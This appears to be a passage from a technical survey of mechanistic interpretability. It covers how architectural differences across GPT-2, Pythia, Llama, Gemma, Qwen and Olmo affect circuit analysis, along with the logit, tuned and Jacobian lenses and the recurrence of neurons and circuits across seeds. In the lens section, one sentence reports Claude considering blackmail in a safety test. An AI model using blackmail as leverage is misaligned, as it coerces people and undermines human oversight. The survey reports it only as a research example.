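| | GPT-2 small | Pythia | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions | Learned | Rotary, in part | Rotary | Rotary | Rotary | Rotary |
| Attention and MLP | In sequence | In parallel | In sequence | In sequence | In sequence | In sequence |
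| MLP | Plain | Plain | Gated | Gated | Gated | Gated |
| Query heads per key-value head | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Normalisation of each part | Before | Before | Before | Before and after | Before | After |
| Query-key normalisation | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Layers with sliding windows | None | None | None | Half | None | Three in four |
| Capped scores | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
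| Output matrix | Tied | Separate | Separate | Tied | Separate | Separate |
| Vocabulary (approximate) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 152,000 | 100,000 |

#### Learned and rotary positions

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, so every component can read a token's position from the residual stream. Rotary models leave the stream alone and rotate the queries and keys inside each head. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention score between positions i and j is

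s_ij = (R_i q_i) · (R_j k_j) = q_iᵀ R_(j−i) k_j

where q is a query, k is a key, and R_i turns pairs of coordinates through angles proportional to i. The rotations combine, so they affect the score only through the distance j − i. Pythia rotates a quarter of each head's coordinates and leaves the rest alone.

Rotary position embeddings complicate the study of attention heads from their weights. In GPT-2, the product of a head's query and key matrices shows which residual stream vectors attend to which. In a fully rotary model, there is a different product for every distance between tokens, so the researcher has to choose a distance first.

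Rotary models also start without a position vector that a head could copy, which GPT-2 appears to use in its second way of building induction heads. However, Prakash and colleagues found heads in Llama-7B, a rotary model, that pass on an object's position in the text by other means. Failing to find GPT-2's position vectors in Llama would therefore be very weak evidence that Llama doesn't keep track of positions.

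#### Attention and MLP in sequence or in parallel

In GPT-2, the MLP receives the stream after the same layer's attention heads have written to it. With normalisation left out,

h_mid = h(l−1) + Attn(h(l−1))

h(l) = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

In Pythia, both parts receive the same input:

h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(h(l−1)) + MLP(h(l−1))

According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, models processing the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" first combine the two names at the "Jordan" token, and MLPs then use the combination to look up what the model knows about him. If an attention head in layer 5 brings the information about "Michael" to "Jordan", the earliest layers where the remaining steps can happen depend on the model's architecture.

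| Step | GPT-2 | Pythia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A head brings "Michael" to "Jordan" | Layer 5 | Layer 5 |
| An MLP looks up "basketball" | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
| A head carries "basketball" to the last word | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |

Pythia's layer 5 MLP can't do the lookup because it doesn't receive that head's output. The same algorithm therefore needs an extra layer in Pythia, and matching components between the two models by layer number would miss the correspondence. Although Pythia 160M and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers, GPT-2 small can carry out up to 24 steps in a row and Pythia only 12.

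The difference also affects path patching and other methods that test connections between components. GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M both have 12 layers with 12 heads each, but GPT-2 small has 936 possible connections from a head to an MLP, and Pythia 160M has 792. A full list of these connections in GPT-2 small would include 144 that don't exist in Pythia 160M.

#### Plain and gated MLPs

A plain MLP multiplies its input x by a matrix, applies a function σ to each resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix. A gated MLP computes two sets of numbers and multiplies them together, one by one:

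plain: W_out σ(W_in x)

gated: W_out [σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

In GPT-2 and Pythia, the activation function σ never outputs less than about −0.17, so a neuron with a large activation always pushes the residual stream in the same direction. A gated neuron can push strongly in either direction because its activation is the product of its gate and a second factor that can be negative. If the gate is 2 and the second factor is 3, the activation is 6, but if the second factor is −3, the activation is −6 and the neuron adds the opposite vector. Researchers often label a neuron from the texts that activate it most, and in a gated model that label may describe only half of what the neuron does.

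Multiplication also causes trouble for methods that divide activations into parts. CircuitKIT, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offers 13 algorithms for finding circuits. One of them, contextual decomposition, splits every activation into a relevant part r and an irrelevant part i. In a gated MLP, it then has to divide a product:

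(r₁ + i₁)(r₂ + i₂) = r₁r₂ + r₁i₂ + i₁r₂ + i₁i₂

The two middle terms belong to both parts, so any way of dividing them is partly arbitrary. Seth and colleagues describe their handling of gated MLPs and rotary positions as approximate, so the same algorithm requires approximations in Llama that it doesn't require in GPT-2.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) gets round this by freezing the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for a particular input. The resulting linear map reproduces the model's output for that input almost exactly, but a different input needs a different map.

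#### Shared keys and values

In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model is running. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. Each head still has its own attention weights and its own part of the output matrix, so researchers can still remove one head's output. But if they replace a head's keys or values, they also change the three other heads in its group, and they can't tell from the effect which of the four heads was responsible.

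Most layers of Olmo 3 use sliding-window attention, so their heads can attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. A head in one of these layers could pass the usual induction test, which repeats a short random sequence, and still be unable to copy anything from 5,000 tokens back.

#### Normalisation

GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries before rescaling the vector. The newer models in the table use RMSNorm, which only rescales:

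RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of x²)

where γ is a learned vector. Older versions of TransformerLens could centre the weights that write to the stream. This is harmless in GPT-2, where LayerNorm removes the average anyway, but in an RMSNorm model it would change the output.

The placement of the normalisation matters more. Olmo 3 normalises the combined output of a layer's heads before adding it to the residual stream, and Gemma 2 normalises both this output and the layer's input. If S is the sum of the heads' outputs, the layer adds γ ⊙ S / RMS(S), so the size of each head's contribution depends on all the others in its layer. Suppose two heads write vectors of equal length at right angles, and γ is the same for every coordinate. Removing one head makes the other's contribution 41% larger, because normalisation rescales the remaining vector to the length the sum had before. In an ablation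 study this could look like a backup head taking over, although nothing in the remaining head has changed.

#### Capped scores, tied matrices and vocabularies

Gemma 2 limits its attention scores and its final logits by replacing a score s with

c · tanh(s / c)

with c at 50 for attention and 30 for logits. Two uncapped logits of 5 and 0 keep a difference of 4.95, whereas logits of 25 and 20 end up only 2.98 apart. The same push on the stream can therefore have quite different effects on the logit difference, the usual measure in studies of indirect object identification. Gemma 3 uses query-key normalisation instead of the caps, so even two generations of Gemma differ here.

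GPT-2 and Gemma reuse their token vectors as the output matrix, which is called tying. In a tied model, the direct path from input to output scores each possible next token v by e_v · e_x, where x is the current token and e_v and e_x are the two tokens' vectors. Swapping the tokens doesn't change the score, so this path alone can't score "Obama" after "Barack" higher than "Barack" after "Obama". Models with separate input and output matrices don't have this restriction.

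Vocabularies differ in which numbers they represent as a single token. Llama 3 can represent 22 as one token, while Gemma and Qwen split it into two digits. An addition circuit in Gemma or Qwen must therefore combine digits from separate positions, but one in Llama 3 doesn't have to for short numbers. Average loss per token isn't comparable between models with different vocabularies, because their tokens cover different amounts of text. Researchers can compare bits per byte instead.

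#### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called a router picks a few of many MLPs for each token:

m = Σ g_e(x) E_e(x), summed over the k experts with the highest router scores

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MoE layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and adds together the weighted outputs of the few it selects for each token. Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 of them for each token. "The MLP in layer 5" is therefore no longer a single function, and an ablation earlier in the network can change which experts the later layers use.

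Some fast methods for finding circuits can miss this. Attribution patching, for example, estimates the effect of replacing an activation without actually making the replacement:

estimated effect = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

where x_u and x′_u are a component's outputs on two prompts, and the gradient measures how sensitive the task score L is to the input of a later component v. A gradient describes small changes, and a small change usually leaves the choice of experts alone. If a full replacement would switch experts, the estimate doesn't include the effect of the switch.

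### The logit lens

The logit lens is the best-known example of a method that worked well on GPT-2 and badly elsewhere. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so anyone can apply the model's last normalisation and its output matrix W_U early:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

This amounts to skipping all the remaining layers. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one, which suggested that the model starts with a rough prediction and refines it layer by layer.

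In 2021, nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on GPT-Neo, an early EleutherAI model, and extracted almost nothing useful. Keeping the last layer instead of skipping it helped only a little. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show an example in which the lens produced no sensible predictions from GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21, even with the last layer kept. They also found that the lens failed on BLOOM and OPT 125M, where its top prediction was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers.

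Weight tying could be part of the explanation. Early in a tied model, the residual stream still contains much of the input token's embedding, so W_U, which uses the same vectors, gives that token a high score. But GPT-2 is also tied, and the logit lens works on it.

Belrose and colleagues give two more general reasons why the logit lens fails on some models. Later layers may add something to the stream whose average is far from zero, which the lens leaves out. Layers may also represent the same information in different coordinates. In Pythia 12B, the pattern of variation in the stream drifted further from its original form every few layers, and two coordinates with extreme values appeared at layer 4. Neither reason identifies a design choice that would predict which models the lens works on.

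Belrose and colleagues also measured how much the lens favours some tokens over others by comparing its average prediction with the model's own. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same gap between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which were trained separately, was 0.0068 bits.

#### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution was to fit a correction for each layer:

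tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

The vector b makes up for the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix A translates between coordinates. For each layer of GPT-2 small, A and b together contain 590,592 fitted numbers. The researchers left the model unchanged and adjusted A and b to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. They used 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each.

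The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens in all the model families tested, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, and it was much less biased. It also carried over to fine-tuned models. On conversations with Vicuna 13B, the chat version of LLaMA 13B, a lens fitted to LLaMA worked about as well as one fitted to Vicuna. On ordinary text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final prediction than the Vicuna lens was.

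But a good match with the final prediction doesn't prove that the model had already reached it, because the lens has its own parameters and might infer an answer that the model works out only later. Belrose and colleagues therefore removed the directions that most affected the lens and found that removing them tended to have an unusually strong effect on the model's output too. This shows that the lens uses information the model also uses, but the model may still need more layers to turn that information into an answer.

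#### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report evidence of this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One question required the model to identify the planet Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and never had Mars as its top prediction. The logit lens showed only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, but showed Mars and then "red" in later layers.

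Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures what happens to the output when the stream changes slightly:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

The average covers 1,000 short texts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. J_l thus shows what a direction in layer l tends to make the model write, immediately or later. On the Mars question, this lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

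Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step. The Jacobian lens found the step most reliably on all six, but its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens did worst. On multi-step questions, removing the directions the Jacobian lens identified changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those the other lenses identified.

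The order reversed when they measured agreement with the model's final prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. The choice of lens should therefore depend on whether researchers want to know what a model will write or how it arrives at that output.

In roughly the first third of the network, no lens gave meaningful results. The tuned lens outperformed the logit lens there almost entirely because of b, which is the same for every input. A constant can improve predictions by favouring common tokens, but it can't show what the model has computed about a particular text. At least in Claude, then, the tuned lens's better scores in early layers are not evidence that the model has already formed a prediction.

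The Jacobian lens has had less testing outside Anthropic. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer attributes most of the improvement over the logit lens to including later tokens, since versions that used only the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens in the main tests. The two lenses gave partly similar results in the OLMo models of Szablewski and colleagues, which is unsurprising because the lenses are identical at the last layer.

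Claude's architecture is not public, so the Anthropic results can't show which design choices the Jacobian lens works with. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens is most informative in Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. This range may differ in other models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) modifies the method by sorting each layer's activations into eight clusters and computing a separate Jacobian for each cluster, because a single average Jacobian may fit very different activations poorly.

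All three lenses also depend on the tokeniser, because they can show only single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison used only single-token intermediate steps. When Claude was considering blackmail in one safety test, the Jacobian lens showed "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues built a whole-word version from Claude's average activations just before each of about 12,700 common words. This version showed "blackmail", but it also sometimes showed the answer early, as the tuned lens does.

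### Failed methods and absent mechanisms

The tuned lens removed most of the logit lens evidence, available in 2021, that GPT-2 refines its predictions gradually and GPT-Neo doesn't. Belrose and colleagues also found signs of gradual refinement without using a lens. In Pythia 6.9B, they compared what each layer added with the direction that would reduce the loss, and the two agreed at least 95% of the time, though only weakly. Removing any single layer except the first barely affected the model's predictions.

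A difference between methods can also look like a difference between models. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues compared the 15 highest-scoring components from several algorithms with 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Three closely related gradient methods found 60% to 67% of these heads. Contextual decomposition found none, because 12 of its 15 components were MLPs and the other three were different heads. Yet its circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well, scoring 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness. Someone who had used a gradient method on GPT-2 and contextual decomposition on Llama might have concluded that the two models do the task differently.

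The choice of faithfulness test can matter just as much. In Gemma 2 2B, one circuit for the same task scored 1.00 when Seth and colleagues patched activations and 0.24 when they set everything outside the circuit to zero. The low score might mean that the circuit is incomplete or that Gemma performs badly when activations are set to zero, so it is poor evidence that Gemma has no such circuit.

Before concluding that a model lacks a mechanism, a researcher should check that the method can find something known to exist in that same model. A second method with different assumptions also helps. The strongest evidence of absence comes from the architecture, which can rule out a mechanism whatever the weights are. For example, Pythia's layer-5 attention heads can't feed its layer-5 MLP, and a one-layer transformer can't form ordinary induction heads.

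### A controlled test of architecture

GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B differ in five of the table's ten rows and also in training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one choice. Bertsch and colleagues avoided this problem with OlmPool, their set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They varied query-key normalisation together with the placement of the other normalisation, grouped-query attention, sliding windows, and the length of the training texts. All the models used the same tokeniser and the same data in the same order, and they started from the same random weights wherever the designs allowed.

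The researchers trained each model on 140 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion from longer texts, and tested it on HELMET, a benchmark of tasks with long inputs. Scores on inputs of about 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The models had performed similarly on short texts, and their training loss only weakly predicted their HELMET scores.

Normalisation had the largest effect of any single choice. Switching the Olmo 3 design to Llama's normalisation raised its score by 6 points, and making the opposite change to Llama 3 lowered its score by 3.8. Sliding windows lowered the score by only 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. The effect of one design choice can therefore depend heavily on the others, so a controlled comparison within one design may not predict the result in another.

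Bertsch and colleagues also measured how much attention the models gave to the first 100 tokens of each of 100 long documents. Heavy attention to the first tokens is known as an *attention sink*. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere, often at the beginning of the text. Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that models without query-key normalisation developed stronger sinks. Across the 26 models, those with stronger sinks tended to score better on long texts, and sink strength accounted for 38% of the variation in scores.

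Query-key normalisation rescales each query and key before the model compares them:

q̂ = γ_q ⊙ q / RMS(q), k̂ = γ_k ⊙ k / RMS(k)

This normalisation prevents a head from raising its attention scores simply by producing longer vectors. It also affected how evenly the heads spread their attention, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One heading suggests that attention became more concentrated, while the text below it says the opposite. Either way, a fixed threshold for counting a head as attending to a token could select different heads in Qwen3 than in Llama 3, even if the heads do similar work.

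Bertsch and colleagues had less success finding a more specific mechanism. They hid a fact in each document and looked for *retrieval heads*, which attend back to such a fact while the model repeats it. Models with query-key normalisation attended less to the hidden fact while processing the document, but retrieval-head scores were very low in all the models. The researchers suggest that the models may be too weak for the test to identify such heads, or that something else governs long-text ability this early in training, but the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

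Other controlled experiments have examined mechanisms more directly, but mostly for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested one-layer models with added information about the preceding token, and another experiment compared standard transformers with ones that grow or repeat layers. The effects described here for gated MLPs, parallel layers and capped scores follow from the equations, but how much these features change the circuits that training produces is still largely unknown. Researchers could use OlmPool to study how normalisation and grouped-query attention change circuits, since Bertsch and colleagues released 38 checkpoints of every model.

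## Training the same design again: seeds and sizes

Bertsch and colleagues changed their models' design and kept the training data the same. Other researchers keep the design and change only the random seed or the size. These changes are the mildest tests of whether a finding generalises, and a finding that fails in a retrained copy of the same model is unlikely to hold in another model family.

### What counts as the same mechanism

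Head numbers are arbitrary because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. The numbering of neurons in an MLP is arbitrary for the same reason. Layer numbers mean more because each layer builds on the output of the ones before it.

Trott bases his approach to this problem on neuroscience, where researchers match cells in different animals by what they do, which genes they express, when they are active and what they connect to. He proposes five ways components of two models can correspond.

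| Correspondence | What the two models share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | A component that does the same job | Both have heads that pass the induction test on repeated random tokens |
| Position | The layer, or the relative depth, where the component is | In both, the heads for a task are about halfway through the network |
| Time of emergence | The point in training when the component appears | In both, induction heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
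| Relation | The way the component interacts with others | In both, induction heads use what a previous-token head wrote in an earlier layer |
| Place in weight space | The geometry of the component's weights | In both, neurons that adjust the model's confidence have large output weights with little direct effect on the logits |

Trott thinks that only a shared function is strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. Matches in other respects strengthen the case, but circuits can match in some respects and not others. He judges that induction heads in different models match in function, time of emergence, relation and relative position.

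The phrase "the same function" is also ambiguous. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish four things that two networks might share: their outputs, the steps they use to compute those outputs, the information in their activations, and the specialised components that carry out the computation. Two networks that sort lists correctly have the same outputs but may use different sorting algorithms.

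A single model may use more than one mechanism for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided tasks into variants and searched for a separate circuit for each variant in the same model. A circuit found on one variant often failed on another. For some pairs of variants, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant, which is the best evidence for two mechanisms. When only one of the two circuits transferred, one mechanism might have included the other, or the two might have overlapped. The search used a gradient-based approximation, so some circuits may have failed because the search missed components. Still, a study that finds one circuit per task in each of ten retrained models may be comparing mixtures of mechanisms.

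### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models do a task by the same algorithm before anyone has worked out what the algorithm is. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so the test uses a sample:

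1. Find the circuit for the task in each model.
2. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should leave the model's way of doing the task alone.
3. Measure how far apart two networks are by how badly a linear map converts the activations of one into those of the other.
4. Check whether two variants of the same model are closer to each other than to the other model. Do this once from each side, and repeat the whole procedure n times.

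If s is the number of times, out of 2n, that the variants of the same model were closer, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

When the variants of the same model are always closer, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. When they are closer only half the time, s is n and the congruity is 1, because the activations don't distinguish the two models. If n is 10 and s is 17, the congruity is 0.3.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known solutions, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-wrote six transformers that solve the task, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so intermediate scores seem to indicate partly similar algorithms.

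Sun and Toneva then applied the test to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to about 2.8 billion weights. Earlier work had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. They conclude that someone who wants to understand how Pythia 2.8B does the task could study Pythia 160M instead.

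The test needs a known circuit, so it saves researchers the work of interpreting a circuit but not of finding one. It can also fail when changes outside the circuit greatly disturb the activations. Variants of one model may then be as far apart as two unrelated models, and the congruity will be high whatever algorithms the models use. Sun and Toneva identify this case in their own analysis.

The answer also depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. At the coarsest level, any two models that give the same answers share an interpretation, while at the finest level only identical networks do. Sun and Toneva compared models of different sizes and families, but not copies of one size retrained with different seeds. That comparison would show how much a change of seed alone reduces congruity.

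### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matches at the level of single neurons. They used five models with the architecture of GPT-2 medium, retrained from different random seeds, and recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For neuron i in model a and neuron j in another model m, they computed the Pearson correlation

ρ_ij = E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

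where v is a neuron's activation on a token, μ its average and σ its standard deviation. Suppose neuron i has activations of 0, 0, 4 and 0 on four tokens. A neuron with activations of 1, 0, 5 and 2 on the same tokens has a correlation of 0.93 with it, and one with 3, 0, 1 and 0 has a correlation of zero.

Each neuron in GPT-2 medium has 98,304 candidates in every other model, so the best correlation will be well above zero by chance. The researchers therefore computed a baseline, in which they replaced the neurons of each layer with random mixtures of those neurons. If the mixtures match neuron i as well as the real neurons do, then the real neurons are nothing special as units. The *excess correlation* is the difference, averaged over the other four models:

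excess_i = average over m of [max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij]

where ρ̄ is the correlation with a random mixture. If a neuron's best matches in the four models are 0.93, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.81, and the baseline averages 0.30, its excess correlation is 0.88 − 0.30, or 0.58. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this number exceeded 0.5, and they say plainly that no principle determines the threshold.

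Only 1,253 neurons in the reference model passed, or about 1.3% (the paper elsewhere gives 1.23%). A neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had a good match in all of them. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

#### Why few matching neurons need not mean few matching features

Two networks can represent the same features and still have few matching neurons. For example, suppose two features vary independently and by equal amounts. In model a, each feature has its own neuron. In model b, one neuron represents the sum of the two features and another represents the difference. Each neuron in a has a correlation of 0.71 with its best match in b, which would fall short of the threshold after subtracting a baseline of 0.30. Model b still has all the information, since adding its two neurons and halving the result recovers the first feature exactly. If b instead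 spreads k features evenly over k neurons, the best correlation falls to 1/√k, which is 0.25 for 16 features.

Gurnee and colleagues take their result as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. Their figure of 1% to 5% measures how often separate training runs give the same feature its own neuron. The share of features two models have in common could be much higher, but estimating it requires a method such as SAEs, which themselves vary between training runs.

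#### What the matching neurons do

The universal neurons are also much easier to interpret than the rest. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Many respond to a single word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form, or a subject such as medicine.

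The pattern of neurons' effects on the output recurs more reliably than the individual neurons do. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, more and more neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years. In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of such a set become much more common. All five retrained models show this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights largely show it too. A general claim about what late MLP layers do can therefore be true even if the same neuron can't be found in each model.

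The share of universal neurons was 4.16% in GPT-2 small, over three times as high as in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that neurons may match less often in larger models. But the share was only 1.26% in Pythia 160M, which has the same dimensions as GPT-2 small, so something other than size must matter too.

#### When they appear

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked the neurons of five retrained copies of GPT-2 small through training, using 5 million tokens of text. They found that 4.74% of neurons were universal at step 100,000, 5.56% at step 200,000 and 5.71% at step 300,000. The threshold for excess correlation affects these percentages far more than the stage of training does. At step 300,000, a threshold of 0.4 gives 11.33% and a threshold of 0.6 gives 2.41%. The percentages are not directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues,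 because Gurnee and colleagues averaged the excess correlation over four models before applying the threshold, while Nandan and colleagues applied it to each pair of models.

Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers over 90% were. The study provides less evidence about when these neurons first appear, because its earliest checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training, when the share of neurons that were universal had already reached most of its later value.

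Removing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially. The paper also reports that removing "all" the other neurons changed them very little, which is hard to believe because the others make up about 94% of the neurons in the MLPs. The method description mentions control neurons, so the comparison may have removed only a sample of the others. If so, the result would show that universal neurons matter more than average, but not that the models can do without the rest.

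### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tested two of his five correspondences, position and time of emergence, on a very simple component. He used the nine extra seeds that van der Wal and colleagues released for each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), which gave him 36 models. At 16 checkpoints of each, he ran the model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words and calculated how much attention every head paid to the preceding token:

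R_h = [1/(n − 1)] Σ A_h(i, i−1), summed over i = 2 to n

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A_h(i, i−1) is the attention weight from token i to the token before it. A head with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 in a sentence of five tokens scores 0.8. For each model and checkpoint, Trott tracked the highest score of any head.

For all four sizes, this score rose sharply around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

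The layers where previous-token heads formed were much less consistent. In the smallest models, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, the middle layers had only a loose tendency to score highest. When Trott instead measured the ratio of a head's attention to the previous token to its attention to the current one, the layer results changed but the timing results did not.

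#### What the correlations show

Trott also computed the correlation between the curves of every pair of models. It averaged 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. These averages are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because nearly any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high correlate strongly.

The choice of checkpoints makes this worse. Twelve of the 16 are at or before step 1,000. The other four are apparently at steps 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000, although the paper's list repeats step 1,000 where it probably means 10,000. Suppose one head does not attend to the previous token up to step 512, then reaches half its final level of attention at step 1,000 and all of it by step 10,000. If a second head still has none at step 1,000 and reaches its final level by step 10,000, the correlation between their curves is 0.96.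 Two heads that rose at step 1,100 and step 9,000 would have a correlation of exactly 1, because both rises would fall between the same two checkpoints. Correlation also ignores the height of the curves, so a head that levels off at 0.4 can correlate perfectly with one that levels off at 0.8.

A correlation of 0.95 is therefore about what two unrelated components would have if both appeared early in training and stayed. A good control would compare previous-token heads with a different kind of component that forms at a similar time. The difference between 0.99 and 0.95 is more informative, since both figures come from the same checkpoints. It suggests that changing the model's size shifts the curve more than changing the seed does. The best evidence for consistent timing is that the sharp rise began at around step 1,000 in so many models.

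Trott measured only where the heads attend. A head that attends to the previous token may copy something useful from it or nothing, so the experiment doesn't establish that the heads have the same function. He chose a simple component and closely related models because he reasoned that if findings generalise anywhere, they should do so here.

### How similar whole training runs are

The PolyPythias runs that Trott used also show how much the seed affects a model's behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues tested all ten runs at each of five sizes on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was similar across seeds, but the runs often gave different answers to the same questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

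κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of questions. Models that score equally well can thus get quite different questions right.

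Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read information such as parts of speech and named entities from the models' activations. The classifiers' scores developed almost identically across seeds, and the curves for different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. This shows that the models acquire similar amounts of this information at similar times. Because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model, the models may still encode it differently.

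Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, ended with unusually low accuracy after sudden spikes in their training loss. To see when these runs went wrong, the researchers grouped checkpoints into five states by statistics of their weights, such as overall size and variance. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers left one state too early and later returned to earlier ones, and these departures began well before their accuracy dropped. But the method predicted a run's final accuracy reliably only with data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so it would not have saved much computing time.

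An outlier run is easy to identify when there are nine others to compare it with. OpenAI released only one run of GPT-2 small, the most studied language model in the field, so nobody can tell whether it is a typical result of its training process.

#### Runs that diverge as they improve

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full predictions instead of their chosen answers. They took five PolyPythias runs at each size and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities p and p′ of two runs:

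KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / p′(v)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and identical predictions give zero. If one run gives "tea" and "coffee" 50% each and another gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 nats. Fehlauer and colleagues preferred this to a correlation, which is close to zero for two untrained models even though their predictions are nearly identical. Each model gives almost the same probability to every token, and the tiny differences between tokens are almost uncorrelated across the two models.

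Up to about step 16, all the runs gave every token nearly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they learned how common each token is, and their predictions became very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context, and their predictions diverged sharply even though every run was getting better at predicting the text. After that, the predictions slowly converged again, faster in the larger models. Those of the smallest models hardly converged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

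The turn at step 2,000 coincides with the rise in in-context learning that accompanies induction heads. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but they only observed that the two happen together.

The seed also matters more for some words than for others. Runs with different seeds agreed well on common words and function words such as "the" and "of", but their predictions for rare words were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. A mechanism that handles frequent grammatical patterns therefore seems more likely to recur across seeds than one that recalls facts about an obscure name, though nobody has tested this directly.

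### Circuits in larger models and at later checkpoints

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The four tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and a "greater-than" task, in which a model that reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32. At each checkpoint, the researchers used a gradient method to rank the model's connections and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

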